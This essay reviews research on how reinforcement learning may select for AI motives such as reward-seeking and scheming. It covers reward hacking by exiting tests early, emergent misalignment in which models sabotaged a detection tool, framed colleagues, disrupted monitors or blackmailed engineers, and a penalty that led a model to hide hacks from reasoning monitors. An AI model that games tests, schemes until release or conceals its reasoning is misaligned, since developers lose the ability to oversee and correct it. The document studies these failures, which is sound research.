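In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) explained the problem with a story about hiring. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and must choose an adult to run it, without résumés, references or a trusted adviser. The money attracts many candidates. Some are *saints*, who want to look after the child's interests. Others are *sycophants*, who will do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are *schemers*, who want the company's wealth and power for their own purposes.

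The child could ask the candidates to explain their plans, but can't tell a good plan from one that only sounds good. If the child picks the adult whose decisions most resemble the child's own, the winner might be a sycophant who runs the company as an eight-year-old would. A trial period would favour whoever made the child happiest, and a schemer could behave perfectly until the trial ended. All three kinds of candidate can do well on every test the child is likely to invent.

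In the analogy, the child is a developer and the hiring process is training. Cotra gives a simpler example of how training can go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose developers show a system many red objects of the same shape and label them all "thneebs". People tend to assume the shape matters, but neural networks usually learn the colour. Both rules give perfect scores in training, so nothing corrects the mistake until the system is shown a thneeb that isn't red.

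A schemer could develop in a similar way. A system in training to design drugs might first acquire a motive to understand chemistry, because this nearly always helps. Later it might learn enough to recognise that it is in training, and that its developers would change it if it put chemistry ahead of medicine. It would then design useful drugs until its release and pursue chemistry afterwards. Cotra presented this as a possibility that experts disagreed about. Optimists expected AI systems to behave more like tools or creatures of habit, and thought the story treated them too much like people.

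### How reward strengthens a motive

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out a more general version of the argument, the *behavioral selection model*. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) calls it the clearest existing discussion of how AI systems' behaviour carries over to new situations.

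In the model, a system contains many patterns that affect its actions, some in almost every situation and others in only a few. A pattern's *influence* is how much the system's actions would change without it. When a pattern leads to an action that earns a high reward, the training algorithm strengthens the pattern along with the action. A motivation's *behavioural fitness* is how much training strengthens it because of the behaviour it produces.

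To estimate fitness, a researcher can follow a chain of causes. If developers reward a system for writing code that passes automatic tests, the chain is roughly:

the code passes the tests → the attempt earns a high reward → training strengthens the patterns behind it → those patterns have influence after release → they affect the wider world

A motive can aim at any point on this chain. A system that wants its code to pass the tests will earn reward, and so will a system that wants the reward itself. A system that wants to control a lot of money in ten years will earn it too, if it understands that it needs reward now to have influence later. But a system that wants only to raise the reward figure in a log file would gain no fitness from editing the file if the edit didn't change the reward that the algorithm uses.

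### Three kinds of motive with the same score

The model identifies three families of motive that could earn the highest possible reward:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or something close to it on the chain, such as continued influence over the system's behaviour.
- *Schemers* want something further along, and seek influence after release as a means to it.
- *Patchworks* combine many narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and sounding polite in conversation. Each needs to work only in its own kind of task.

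Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains why the first family includes more than reward-seekers. Suppose developers truthfully offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful in a sealed experiment. A reward-seeker would accept, but a system that wanted continued influence would refuse because its developers might respond by retraining it or cancelling its release.

The three families could behave almost identically in training and very differently afterwards. A reward-seeker would probably keep doing whatever its developers appeared to reward. A schemer would likely seek power, since power helps with almost any long-term goal. A patchwork might behave much as it did in training, or unpredictably in situations that none of its narrow motives fitted.

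The motive developers intended is not among the three because rewards are often flawed. Suppose one automatic test in five mistakenly accepts only a wrong answer. A system motivated to give users correct code will fail those tests, while systems with any of the three motives will write whatever the tests accept. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by correcting the tests, but mistakes are harder to find when the task is harder to check.

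Even so, the intended motive may survive, because the outcome also depends on each motive's initial influence and on how long training lasts. Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model learns from a great deal of text about honest and helpful behaviour, and its developers usually train it on examples of such behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the text about AI in a model's training data also affects how well the model behaves, and that later training weakens this effect without removing it.

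### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The intended motive starts with 90 per cent of the influence over a system's behaviour, reward-seeking has 9 per cent and scheming has 1 per cent. Because of the faulty tests, the intended motive gets a reward of 0.8, while the other two get 1.0. Each round of training multiplies each motive's share by exp(0.1 × its reward), then rescales the shares to total 100 per cent.

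| Rounds of training | Intended motive | Reward-seeking | Scheming | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 54.9% | 40.6% | 4.5% | 0.89 |
| 200 | 14.2% | 77.3% | 8.6% | 0.97 |
| 300 | 2.2% | 88.0% | 9.8% | 1.00 |

Over 100 rounds, the two better-rewarded motives each grow by a factor of e² (about 7.4) relative to the intended one. The developers would see only the last column, which looks like steady progress.

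Reward-seeking and scheming earn the same reward, so the ratio between their shares stays at its starting value of nine to one. If their starting shares were swapped, scheming would have 40.6 per cent after 100 rounds, and the average reward in each round would be unchanged. The developers therefore can't tell from behaviour in training which of the two is growing.

Better tests would make a large difference. If the intended motive earned 0.95 instead of 0.8, it would still have about 85 per cent of the influence after 100 rounds. With a perfect reward, it would keep its original 90 per cent.

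The constant nine-to-one ratio depends on the rule used to update the shares. In policy gradient, a common form of reinforcement learning, a pattern gains more when it earns more than the average reward, but also when the system tries it more often. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, under an idealised version of this rule, if two patterns both earn the maximum reward, the more common one pulls further ahead. With the starting shares and rewards in the illustration, by the time the intended motive had fallen to half, reward-seeking would have about 48 per cent and scheming about 2 per cent, a ratio of about 25 to 1. A small difference at the start could therefore matter even more than the table suggests.

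The research group Geodesic ran simulations with a similar rule in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. In one part, honest work earns 0.8 on average, because the system can solve only 80 per cent of the problems, while a cheat that always works earns 1.0. If the system rarely cheats at the start, it learns honest work first, but it still learns to cheat with enough further training. When each update uses only a few attempts, systems with the same starting point can end up with different habits because of what they happened to try early on.

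### When could reward-seeking take over?

Reward-seeking starts at 9 per cent in the illustration, but in a real system it might be far rarer. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical model from 2026, explores when it could grow from almost nothing. The model divides a system's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it does not. If p is the probability of the first kind, the system's expected reward is

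p × (average reward with such reasoning) + (1 − p) × (average reward without it).

As training proceeds, p rises if reasoning about reward earns more reward than not doing so. The system also improves faster at whichever kind of attempt it makes more often, so if p is small, it mostly practices its ordinary habits, and these may catch up before reward-seeking has spread. In a single training environment, meaning one type of task with its own grader, reward-seeking therefore prevails only if it earns more reward from the start and ordinary habits improve too slowly to close the gap, or if it improves fast enough to overtake them.

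More varied training can change the result. Careful indentation helps with code and not with a medical question, but working out what the grader will reward could help with both. If reasoning about reward carries over between environments better than ordinary habits do, each new environment strengthens it everywhere. In the simulations, such reasoning needed more environments to become dominant when it was rarer at the start. Each tenfold fall in its starting probability multiplied the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor.

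This prediction is awkward for developers, who vary training to make systems more useful. But it assumes that reasoning about reward earns more reward on average and carries over to other tasks at least as well as other skills do. Some ordinary skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over widely. The model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the system when it does think about reward. That seems unrealistic, though dropping the assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to win. *Physics of RL* recommends measuring these quantities in small, purpose-built systems, and warns against taking the model's details too seriously.

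### Where the comparison with hiring fails

Economic models of who applies for a job assume that people choose whether to apply and have an outside option. Neither is true of a policy in AI training, so the models' predictions do not hold for it.

The difference is clearest when everyone's pay rises. A higher salary changed who applied in Mexico, but in reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change what the system learns, because the updates depend on how far each reward is above or below the average. Some employers hope to filter out greedy applicants by offering low pay, but developers can't filter out reward-seeking by lowering every reward equally. They have to change which behaviours are rewarded more than others.

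A schemer might have something a little like an outside option. If it could reach its goal another way, perhaps by copying itself to computers its developers do not control, it might give up some reward to try. But this would affect what a schemer does once it exists, not which motives are present when training begins.

In AI training, the closest equivalent to an applicant pool is the set of patterns in the system at the end of pretraining. Developers can shape this pool by choosing the text from which the patterns form, whereas an employer can influence who applies only through the offer and the advertising.

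### Selection and effort in one system

Reinforcement learning is more like keeping staff under performance pay than recruiting them. Patterns that earn less reward than average lose influence, much as slow installers tended to leave the car-glass company Safelite under piece rates. Training can also fail to select for or against a motive that matters only in unmeasured work, as may have happened with teachers' generosity under Rwanda's performance bonus.

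Safelite could distinguish installers who left from those who sped up, but an AI developer can't easily make the equivalent distinction, because training changes the model as well as selecting among the patterns within it.

Barzdukas and colleagues study the simplest case, in which a system is a mixture of fixed policies and training changes only each policy's share of the mixture. Any improvement is then entirely a selection effect, as in the table above. They showed that this case is possible by building small language models that behaved roughly this way, but they do not claim that ordinary systems do. In *Physics of RL*, the system's skills also improve while the shares change. The two effects reinforce each other, since a pattern with a larger share gets more practice.

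Sometimes it may be unclear which effect has occurred. Suppose a system that wants to follow its developers' wishes keeps losing reward because it won't write wrong answers to pass faulty tests. Training might strengthen a rival motive to pass the tests by any means. Or it might leave the system's motives unchanged but lead it to believe that the developers want the wrong answers. Both changes raise the reward by the same amount. The two resulting systems would behave differently only if the developers convinced them that they did not want wrong answers, because the system that had been trying to follow their wishes would then stop giving them.

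Developers can copy a system and train the copies under different rewards, whereas economists can't observe the same teacher under two contracts at the same time. This makes it easy to measure the total effect of a reward, but it doesn't separate selection from effort, because each copy starts to change as soon as its training begins.

### Testing before release

Developers usually test a system before releasing it, much as an employer screens applicants, and can hold back or retrain one that does badly. The local panels' choices in Zambia give some hope that good screening can make up for an imperfect applicant pool.

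Some motives are much easier to detect than others. According to Redwood Research, reward-seekers will probably be noticeable at first. Developers could give a system real control over its own reward in a sealed experiment and tell it so. A reward-seeker that believed them would set its reward to the maximum. A schemer, or a system that wanted continued influence, would have good reason to leave the reward alone, because it would want to be released.

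In an invented example, 100 training runs produce 55 systems with the intended motive, 40 reward-seekers and 5 schemers. A test catches 80 per cent of the reward-seekers and 20 per cent of the schemers, and passes every system with the intended motive. That leaves 55 systems with the intended motive, 8 reward-seekers and 4 schemers. The test is worth running, since it raises the share of systems with the intended motive from 55 to 82 per cent. But it also raises the share of schemers among the systems with unintended motives from one in nine to one in three.

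The problem gets worse if developers keep retraining a system until it passes. The test then becomes part of training, and the system may learn to distrust the offer or to behave well whenever it recognises a test. Redwood Research points out that competition could push developers to retrain in this way, because the alternatives would be to release a system with visible faults or to fall behind their rivals.

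Developers can also examine the computations inside a system, whereas an employer has only a candidate's words and behaviour. A schemer that can choose its answers may have little control over how its internal computations look to developers. If methods for examining these computations become reliable, developers would be in a better position than the child in Cotra's story. The methods are not yet reliable enough to determine a system's motives.

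### Does reward become the goal?

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the idea that training a system with reward makes it want reward. Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, for example, the reward strengthens whatever the robot was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward unless they were involved too.

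Turner also objects to the inference that selecting systems for high reward yields systems that seek reward. Such selection equally favors systems that pursue anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as a tidy room. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim in life.

Most of this is compatible with the behavioral selection model, because Turner's robot is an example of a patchwork, which may be just as fit as a reward-seeker. The remaining disagreement is about which is more likely. A patchwork has no suitable motive for a new kind of task. If the system already has some tendency to work out what earns reward, that tendency will do better on the new task, and training will strengthen it. This reasoning, which underlies *Physics of RL*, is more persuasive for systems with very varied training than for a robot that only tidies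 rooms.

One of Turner's original arguments was that a system would not know about reward early in training, so other motives would take hold first. Turner has since withdrawn this argument for language models, which learn about reward in pretraining, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that puts the reward signal ahead of the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker tendency: an OpenAI model sided more with its grader as training went on. A system can follow its grader's preferences without valuing the reward signal for its own sake, so both Turner and the critics could be right.

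### The order of events

The chain of causes shows which motives would earn the most reward, but training can reward only what a system tries. A system might attempt a crude cheat early on, lose reward when the grader catches it, and never discover a subtler cheat that would have worked. Its final motives would then depend on a long series of accidents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks because of this dependence on history.

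Mallen accepts that the behavioral selection model will not be much help if such effects are strong. In Geodesic's simulations, long training eventually overcame an honest start, which partly answers this concern. But in the mathematics behind that result, every action always has some chance of being tried. Real training ends after a limited number of attempts, so many current systems probably finish without finding every cheat that would have been rewarded.

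### Counting possible motives

Some researchers expect scheming because almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to earn reward now, whereas only a few motives aim at reward itself. Carlsmith discusses this *counting argument* in *Scheming AIs* (2023), including the claim that goals reaching beyond a single training episode greatly outnumber goals confined to one.

The argument is weak because it treats a count of possibilities as a probability. A job applicant could have any of a million private agendas and only one way of being loyal, but we can't infer from this how many applicants have an agenda. In the numerical illustration, scheming starts with 1 per cent of the influence whether that share covers one long-term goal or a thousand. For the count to matter, the argument's defenders need a reason to think training is about equally likely to arrive at each goal.

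Other considerations might supply the missing weights, but they conflict. A single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler for a network to represent than a patchwork of goals, which would favour both schemers and fitness-seekers, though Carlsmith thinks the benefits of simplicity are probably small. A schemer also has to work out that reward serves its long-term goal, and be ready to stop pursuing reward when it no longer does. Redwood Research suggests that this extra reasoning might fade during training, where the system never needs it, and leave a plain fitness-seeker. The 1 per cent in the illustration could therefore be much too high or much too low.

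### Motives that change through reflection

The behavioral selection model treats motives as patterns that rewards strengthen or weaken. People also change their motives by thinking about them, as when someone decides that ambition has made them a bad parent. In 2026, Mallen conceded that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, and that these might be the main cause of an AI system's motives. Mallen still considers the model useful for predicting the motives of systems in the short to medium term.

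An advanced system might notice that two of its motives conflict and settle on one, even though both had earned the same reward. Systems that share notes or a lasting memory could also pass motives to one another after release, somewhat as new employees pick up their colleagues' attitudes. Some of those motives might never have earned reward in training, and a test before release could not have found them because they did not yet exist.

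## Training experiments on what motivations AI models acquire

When several motives would earn the same reward, a model's scores don't show which one training has strengthened. Researchers can learn more by keeping the rewarded behaviour the same, changing something else about the training, and then testing the model in situations unlike those it trained on. If two copies of a model learn the same behaviour but act differently in the new situations, the rewarded behaviour alone can't explain the difference. The two-stage design in hiring relies on similar reasoning.

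### How an unrewarded trait can spread

Training can strengthen a trait that nobody rewards if the trait tends to appear in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow the average level of a trait from one generation to the next. For an AI model, the equation is

change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs).

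Here s is a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The first term, selection, is positive if answers that show the trait more strongly tend to become more likely. The second term, transmission, covers any change Δs in the score of the same answer.

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions that come with a hint from the user. It follows the hint in 40 answers out of 100, and 30 of those are correct. Of the other 60 answers, 30 are correct. A training step then makes each correct answer 10 per cent more likely, which makes each wrong one 15 per cent less likely. The model now follows the hint in 30 × 1.1 + 10 × 0.85 = 41.5 answers out of 100. Following hints has become more common, even though the reward depended only on being correct. If only 10 of the 40 hint-following answers had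 been correct, and 50 of the other 60, the number of hint-following answers would have fallen to 36.5.

Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment like this with a small language model and arithmetic questions. They rewarded correct answers and nothing else, but varied the share of training hints that were right from 10 to 90 per cent. They then measured how much wrong hints swayed the model on a fixed set of 512 questions. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes, though results varied among runs with equally reliable hints.

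The equation describes a population of answers, not motives, so its two terms only resemble the selection effect and the effort effect. A given answer either copies a wrong hint or doesn't, whichever version of the model wrote it, so the second term is zero and the whole change counts as selection. The calculation can't show whether the model now tries to please users or just copies the letter in the hint. The test questions were also much like the training questions, so the experiment didn't test whether the trait carried over to other situations.

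Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could reduce the guesswork about which motives training favours, if researchers can find traits that reliably indicate a motive.

### Models that learn to cheat on coding tests

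*Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They told a pretrained model about several hacks, either in its instructions or through extra training documents, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that were vulnerable to those hacks. One hack was to end the program early with the code that signals success, so that the tests never finished.

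The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in situations with no coding tests to pass. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12 per cent of attempts. Standard safety training on conversations then improved its behaviour in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an *agent*, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools.

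Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*. Comparing a model that learned to cheat with one that did not can show that the spread happens, but not that cheating always has this effect, because the two models learned different behaviour.

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic has not released the model or all the details of its training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. When the instructions described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack under most training settings. When the models knew about the hacks only from training documents, the two Olmo models learned to use them and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

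The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The table shows how often the Olmo models that had learned from documents misbehaved in two of the six tests, and on average across all six.

| Model and training run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitoring system | Average over six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
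| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

In the first row, a single test accounts for 10.8 points of the 12.8 average. The two runs of the smaller model also gave quite different results, although the only difference between the runs was random variation.

Golechha and colleagues also put each model through the same training with the hacks disabled. The larger Olmo model misbehaved clearly more often after learning to hack than after honest training. The evidence for the smaller one is weaker because honest training also made it slightly worse. In two of the four models, the documents about hacking increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened in Anthropic's experiment. A model can apparently pick up some bad behaviour just from text about cheating, so an experiment without the comparison to honest training might attribute too much of the misbehaviour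 to the reward.

Models also differ in how readily they extend a cheat to new tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers had trouble getting models to learn to hack through reinforcement learning, and suspect this is because Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. In experiments that trained models on examples, GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily. A model's existing tendencies therefore seem to affect what it learns from the same flawed test, as the behavioral selection model would predict.

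### Giving a model permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed tasks with instructions that said exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still learned to cheat almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This comparison comes much closer to holding the rewarded behaviour fixed, since both models cheated on the same tests and only the instructions differed. It suggests that cheating leads to other misbehaviour partly because of what cheating means in context, such as whether the instructions allow it.

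In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, by training models on written examples instead of rewards. In their simplest experiment, every example answered a maths question in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these examples normally learns both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example and removed it for testing, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. A model trained with an instruction about capitals instead learned to answer in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

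They then trained a model on code with hidden security flaws. Earlier work had found that training on such code makes models express hostile views on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this effect. The model still learned to write insecure code, and did so even after the instruction was removed.

Tan and colleagues think inoculation works by making the training examples less surprising. If the instructions describe an evil assistant, a harmful answer is already likely, so training changes the model little. Without those instructions, the same answer is unlikely, and training makes it more likely through changes that also affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

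Two further experiments support this explanation. A placebo instruction that talked about writing code but did not mention the flaws had no protective effect, so the instruction's meaning matters, not just its presence. In the other experiment, the researchers taught a model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned the associations.

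Inoculation prompting is the nearest counterpart in AI training to changing a job advertisement while keeping the job the same. BRAC's recruitment leaflets in Uganda differed in one line about earnings, and women who saw the high-pay version were more likely to think the job was about making money. The instructions in Anthropic's experiment differed in a line about whether cheating was allowed. In both cases, the line changed what the same activity seemed to be for, and the results differed.

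The training instruction resembles a recruitment leaflet, but it works differently. A leaflet changes who applies, and a woman who decides not to apply keeps the motives she had. A model can't decline training, so the instruction changes what that model becomes, not which of several candidates takes the job. The result is therefore not pure selection in the economist's sense.

A recruit also remembers the advertisement, whereas developers remove the instruction before they release the model. The unwanted trait may then survive but appear only in response to a cue. Tan and colleagues found that adding "You write insecure code" during testing could bring back broad misbehaviour in an inoculated model, even though that sentence had not appeared in training and contained no request for hostile behaviour. An inoculated model may therefore look safer than it is if its tests don't include such a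 cue.

Golechha and colleagues got much less clear results from inoculation. They trained the smaller Olmo model with six versions of the instructions, and it learned to hack with every version, fastest when told to hack. But misbehaviour on the two main tests was highest with inoculating instructions, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. They tried this with only one model and a training setting they later suspected of reducing emergent misalignment. Inoculation clearly can work, but a developer cannot assume it will work on a new model without testing it.

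### Teaching a model the reasons

A model can also learn to act well in its training tasks without learning to act well elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could get its way by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time. The table shows how often it did so after different kinds of extra training. A *token* is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

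| Extra training | Tokens of training text | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Declining the unethical option in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| Declining it in similar dilemmas and explaining the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

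The second and third rows come close to the ideal experiment. Every training answer in both rows declined the unethical option, but in the third row the model more often discussed its values when declining. To get these answers, the researchers gave the model that wrote them extra instructions about ethics, then removed the instructions before training. Training on these answers cut the failure rate by 12 percentage points more than training on the second row's answers.

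The last row is more surprising. In those examples, a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the training never required the model itself to resist temptation. Yet it improved as much on the dilemmas as the model with 28 times as much training on similar cases. It also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour, where training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehaviour.

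In the last step of preparing the examples of advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. A model trained on advice that had not been rewritten this way still made the unethical choice 19 per cent of the time. A company that copied the format but used mediocre answers might therefore gain very little.

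Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the documents did not resemble the test. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

The researchers think that because the older model's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining when given unfamiliar agent tasks. That included stories in which AIs turn on their makers. Consistent with this explanation, the model behaved worse when the AI in a research sabotage scenario had a name other than Claude.

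In their experiments, they also trained the model on very well-behaved answers after instructing it to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals. This reduced misbehaviour more than training on the same kind of answer without the instruction. The result fits Tan and colleagues' account of surprise, since a good answer to an invitation to behave badly is unexpected, so training on it presumably changes the model more.

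The researchers tried many versions of their training data and judged them partly by results on the dilemmas, so some of the success may come from choosing data that happened to suit that test. The broader audit provides a separate check. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to hack if its training rewarded hacking.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the computations inside models, gave a bleaker assessment seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

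The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had to search for training that carried over, and their most obvious first attempt mostly failed. But Lindsey's statement is the better guide to what a developer should expect from new training, because it draws on problems with recent models in real use rather than on one set of fictional dilemmas.

### Penalising what a model writes

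Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. Developers could also penalise a model whenever this reasoning mentions cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that penalised shortcuts in the written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

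If those signs are a fair measure of how much the model cheated, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

Selection acts on what is measured, and the penalty measured what the model wrote about its shortcuts better than whether it took them.

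In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the silence. Training could have reinforced silence because it occurred in answers that escaped the penalty, even if the model had no wish to hide anything.

The effect may be smaller in other companies' models. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models have generally been better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A model with less control might be less able to leave out the incriminating words while continuing to cheat.

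### Testing whether a model seeks reward

The models in the UK study learned to hack even when instructed not to. Training would have produced the same result if it had only strengthened the hacks themselves, without the models thinking about reward, as Turner's argument about reward predicts. The result therefore doesn't show that the models wanted reward more than they wanted to obey.

A researcher can separate these explanations by changing only what a model believes about the reward. In an invented example, one copy of a model learns that its grader prefers short answers, and another learns that the grader prefers long ones. Both learn that users want long answers. If the first copy gives short answers 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the 30-point gap measures how much beliefs about the grader affect behaviour. The second copy's short answers must have another cause,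 such as habit, because it has learned that both the grader and users want long ones.

In the example, the first copy can also earn a reward for behaviour users don't want, since they prefer long answers. A model that follows the grader in that case puts the reward, or the grader's approval, ahead of its users.

Højmark and colleagues used contrasting beliefs like these to show that an OpenAI model came to side more with its grader during training. This is stronger evidence than reward hacking alone, because a fixed habit would not change with the model's beliefs about the grader. Still, a model might follow the grader because it treats the grader's preferences as the best available description of the task. To rule that out, a test would have to reward something the model clearly understands to be outside the task or against its purpose.

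Such offers work only if the model believes them. Golechha and colleagues added various sentences to the instructions of a version of the larger Olmo model that had learned to hack. Sentences suggesting that it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than sentences asking it to behave well. The samples were small, and a comparison model that had not learned to hack behaved slightly worse when given the same kind of hint. But if the effect is real, a model that turns down a suspiciously generous reward may do so only because it has recognised the test.

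### Habits, roles and motives

Some people read all these results as evidence about habits or roles rather than motives. Pretraining text contains many kinds of character. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, a forum post, argues that a model trained on bad behaviour infers from the context which role to play. On this view, the model should misbehave in some fraction of its answers, and that fraction should be higher when the training examples break the usual norms more openly. Stating the purpose of the training more clearly should reduce the misbehaviour, as inoculation prompting can.

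An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports the idea of roles. They trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it then gave more hostile answers to unrelated questions. Praising bad recorder music doesn't advance a hostile goal, so it's hard to see how the training could have strengthened such a goal by rewarding actions that served it. The training may instead have made the model more likely to play an odd or contrary character, along with that character's other unpleasant traits. The effect of changing Claude's name in the research sabotage scenario also fits this account.

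The uneven results in the UK study look more like habits than a general aim of escaping human control. A model with that aim would have reason both to disrupt a monitoring system and to frame a colleague, but the first Olmo run did one in 65 per cent of tests and the other in 4 per cent. A small model might have the aim but lack the skill to pursue it in some of the tests, though a collection of narrow tendencies still seems the simpler explanation.

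The sabotage at Anthropic is harder to explain as a habit. Weakening a detection tool is a different action from exploiting a coding test, and it makes sense only given what the tool would do. A model playing a villain might also do it, but the villain's aims would then be guiding its actions. A role can therefore include motives, whether the model learned them from fiction or through reward.

The two readings differ mainly over where models' motives come from, and less over whether models have them. If pretraining supplies whole characters and later training changes which one appears, developers have good reason to work on the text that forms those characters, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their stories. If reward builds motives piece by piece, correcting faulty tests matters more. Existing experiments give some support to both readings.

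Researchers could learn more by changing an action's consequences while keeping the scenario almost the same. For example, they could tell a model that has learned to hack that the detection tool will check only other companies' systems. If the model stopped weakening the tool, that would suggest it had been trying to protect itself. If it continued, a habit of sabotage or a generally villainous role would be a more likely explanation.
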